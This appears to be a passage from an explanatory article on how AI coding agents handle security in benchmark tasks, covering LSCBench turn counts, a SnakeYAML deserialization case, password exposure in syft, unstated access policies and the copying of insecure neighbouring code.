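Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns per LSCBench task and had the highest joint pass rate. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. For most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones on tasks of the same size, but Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took markedly more turns on their secure repository solutions. Wu and colleagues infer that agents choose a secure design while writing the code rather than reaching it through extra checking afterwards.

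One case study shows how careful work can miss an attack entirely. The task was to write the YAML import service using the Java library SnakeYAML. The specification requires the service to parse each file into a mapping of names to values, but leaves the choice of parser settings to the agent. Kimi K3 read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class and tested it with 27 checks of its own. It then found that the service would report a damaged archive as a successful but empty import, fixed this, and extended its tests to 33 checks.

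None of the 33 checks used a hostile file. Kimi K3 parsed the text with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which keeps the parser's unsafe default settings. Its code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used SnakeYAML's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects hostile files, and passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 also kept the unsafe defaults, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code didn't compile.

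The number of turns is a crude measure of effort, because a model can do a lot of reasoning in one turn. All six models also ran at their highest reasoning setting, so the comparison can't show how more reasoning would affect a given model's results.

Experiments that hold the model constant give mixed results. Vero and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BaxBench as a plain model and as an agent in OpenHands. The agent's extra steps seem to have helped only when the prompt named the weaknesses. In that case, its joint pass rate was 39.0%, compared with 35.4% for the plain model. Without a reminder, the agent's rate was slightly lower than the plain model's (31.8%, compared with 32.9%).

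Patir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in Codex without any security reminder, and its joint pass rate rose from 60.5% to 91.6% on CWEval and from 34.2% to 41.8% on BaxBench. They attribute the gains to having files and a shell when building software. That can't be the whole explanation on CWEval, because the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from 71% to 95%. Being able to run code can evidently improve security in some settings, even though extra turns didn't distinguish secure solutions from vulnerable ones on LSCBench.

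### Is security a side effect of writing good code?

Wu and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, without thinking about how someone might attack it. This fits the results by weakness family, where agents did best on memory safety and worst on weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold.

For example, in a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, the agent had to define a group of settings that includes a password. GLM-5.3 looked at how neighbouring settings were written and followed the same convention, and syft then printed the password in its reports. All six models did the same. According to Wu and colleagues, no model mentioned in any trajectory that the value is a password. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the settings appeared in the report and treated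 this as correct.

#### Silence in the specification

These failures may also come from specifications that leave out what the program must not do. In the syft specification, this group of settings is listed as appearing in the reports, so printing all of it is a natural reading. In a task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the agent writes a function that reads a file from a given address. The secure version reads only files inside the models folder, but this limit isn't in the specification, and a developer might reasonably want to load a file from somewhere else. An agent could recognise that letting the function read any file is dangerous and still not know which files to allow.

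Agents do much better when they are told the policy. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents to build web applications and tested 25 stated requirements, such as rejecting a request for job listings from someone who isn't logged in. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that Claude Code met 84.7% of them and Codex 83.3%. The study had only 12 sessions and its tasks differed from LSCBench's, but it suggests that agents can usually implement an access policy once they have one.

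The reminder experiment fits both explanations. With an added sentence asking for secure code, three of the models wrote secure solutions to about half of the deserialization, path-handling and memory-safety tasks, but scores for information exposure and request forgery were still among the lowest. The reminder doesn't supply a missing policy, and it may not make a model consider how people will use the program.

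Missing instructions explain the SnakeYAML failures less well. The service needs only names and values, so an agent could infer that an uploaded file does not need to create Java objects. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which both left this hole open, secured only 19% and 14% of deserialization tasks without the reminder. With it, they secured about half, which suggests that they could often write a defence but didn't apply it unless reminded.

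#### Copying the code nearby

Agents may also follow the surrounding code, as GLM-5.3 did in syft. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* with 20 pairs of tasks made from real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. In a second experiment with 96 web application tasks, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours. Warning the agents to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

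The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their vulnerable code. They pointed to similar code in the project in 76.5% of cases when asked why they had written it that way. Such explanations are weak evidence by themselves, but the paired tasks support them.

These results complicate the side-effect explanation. The C and C++ tasks all concern memory safety, where good coding habits are supposed to keep code secure. If an agent wrote the necessary checks out of habit, insecure code elsewhere in the project should make little difference.

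Agents can also produce secure code by copying. In the web application tasks, they wrote secure code more often when the neighbouring code was secure than when there was none. A solution can therefore pass the security tests because the agent followed a good example or because the model remembered a fix.
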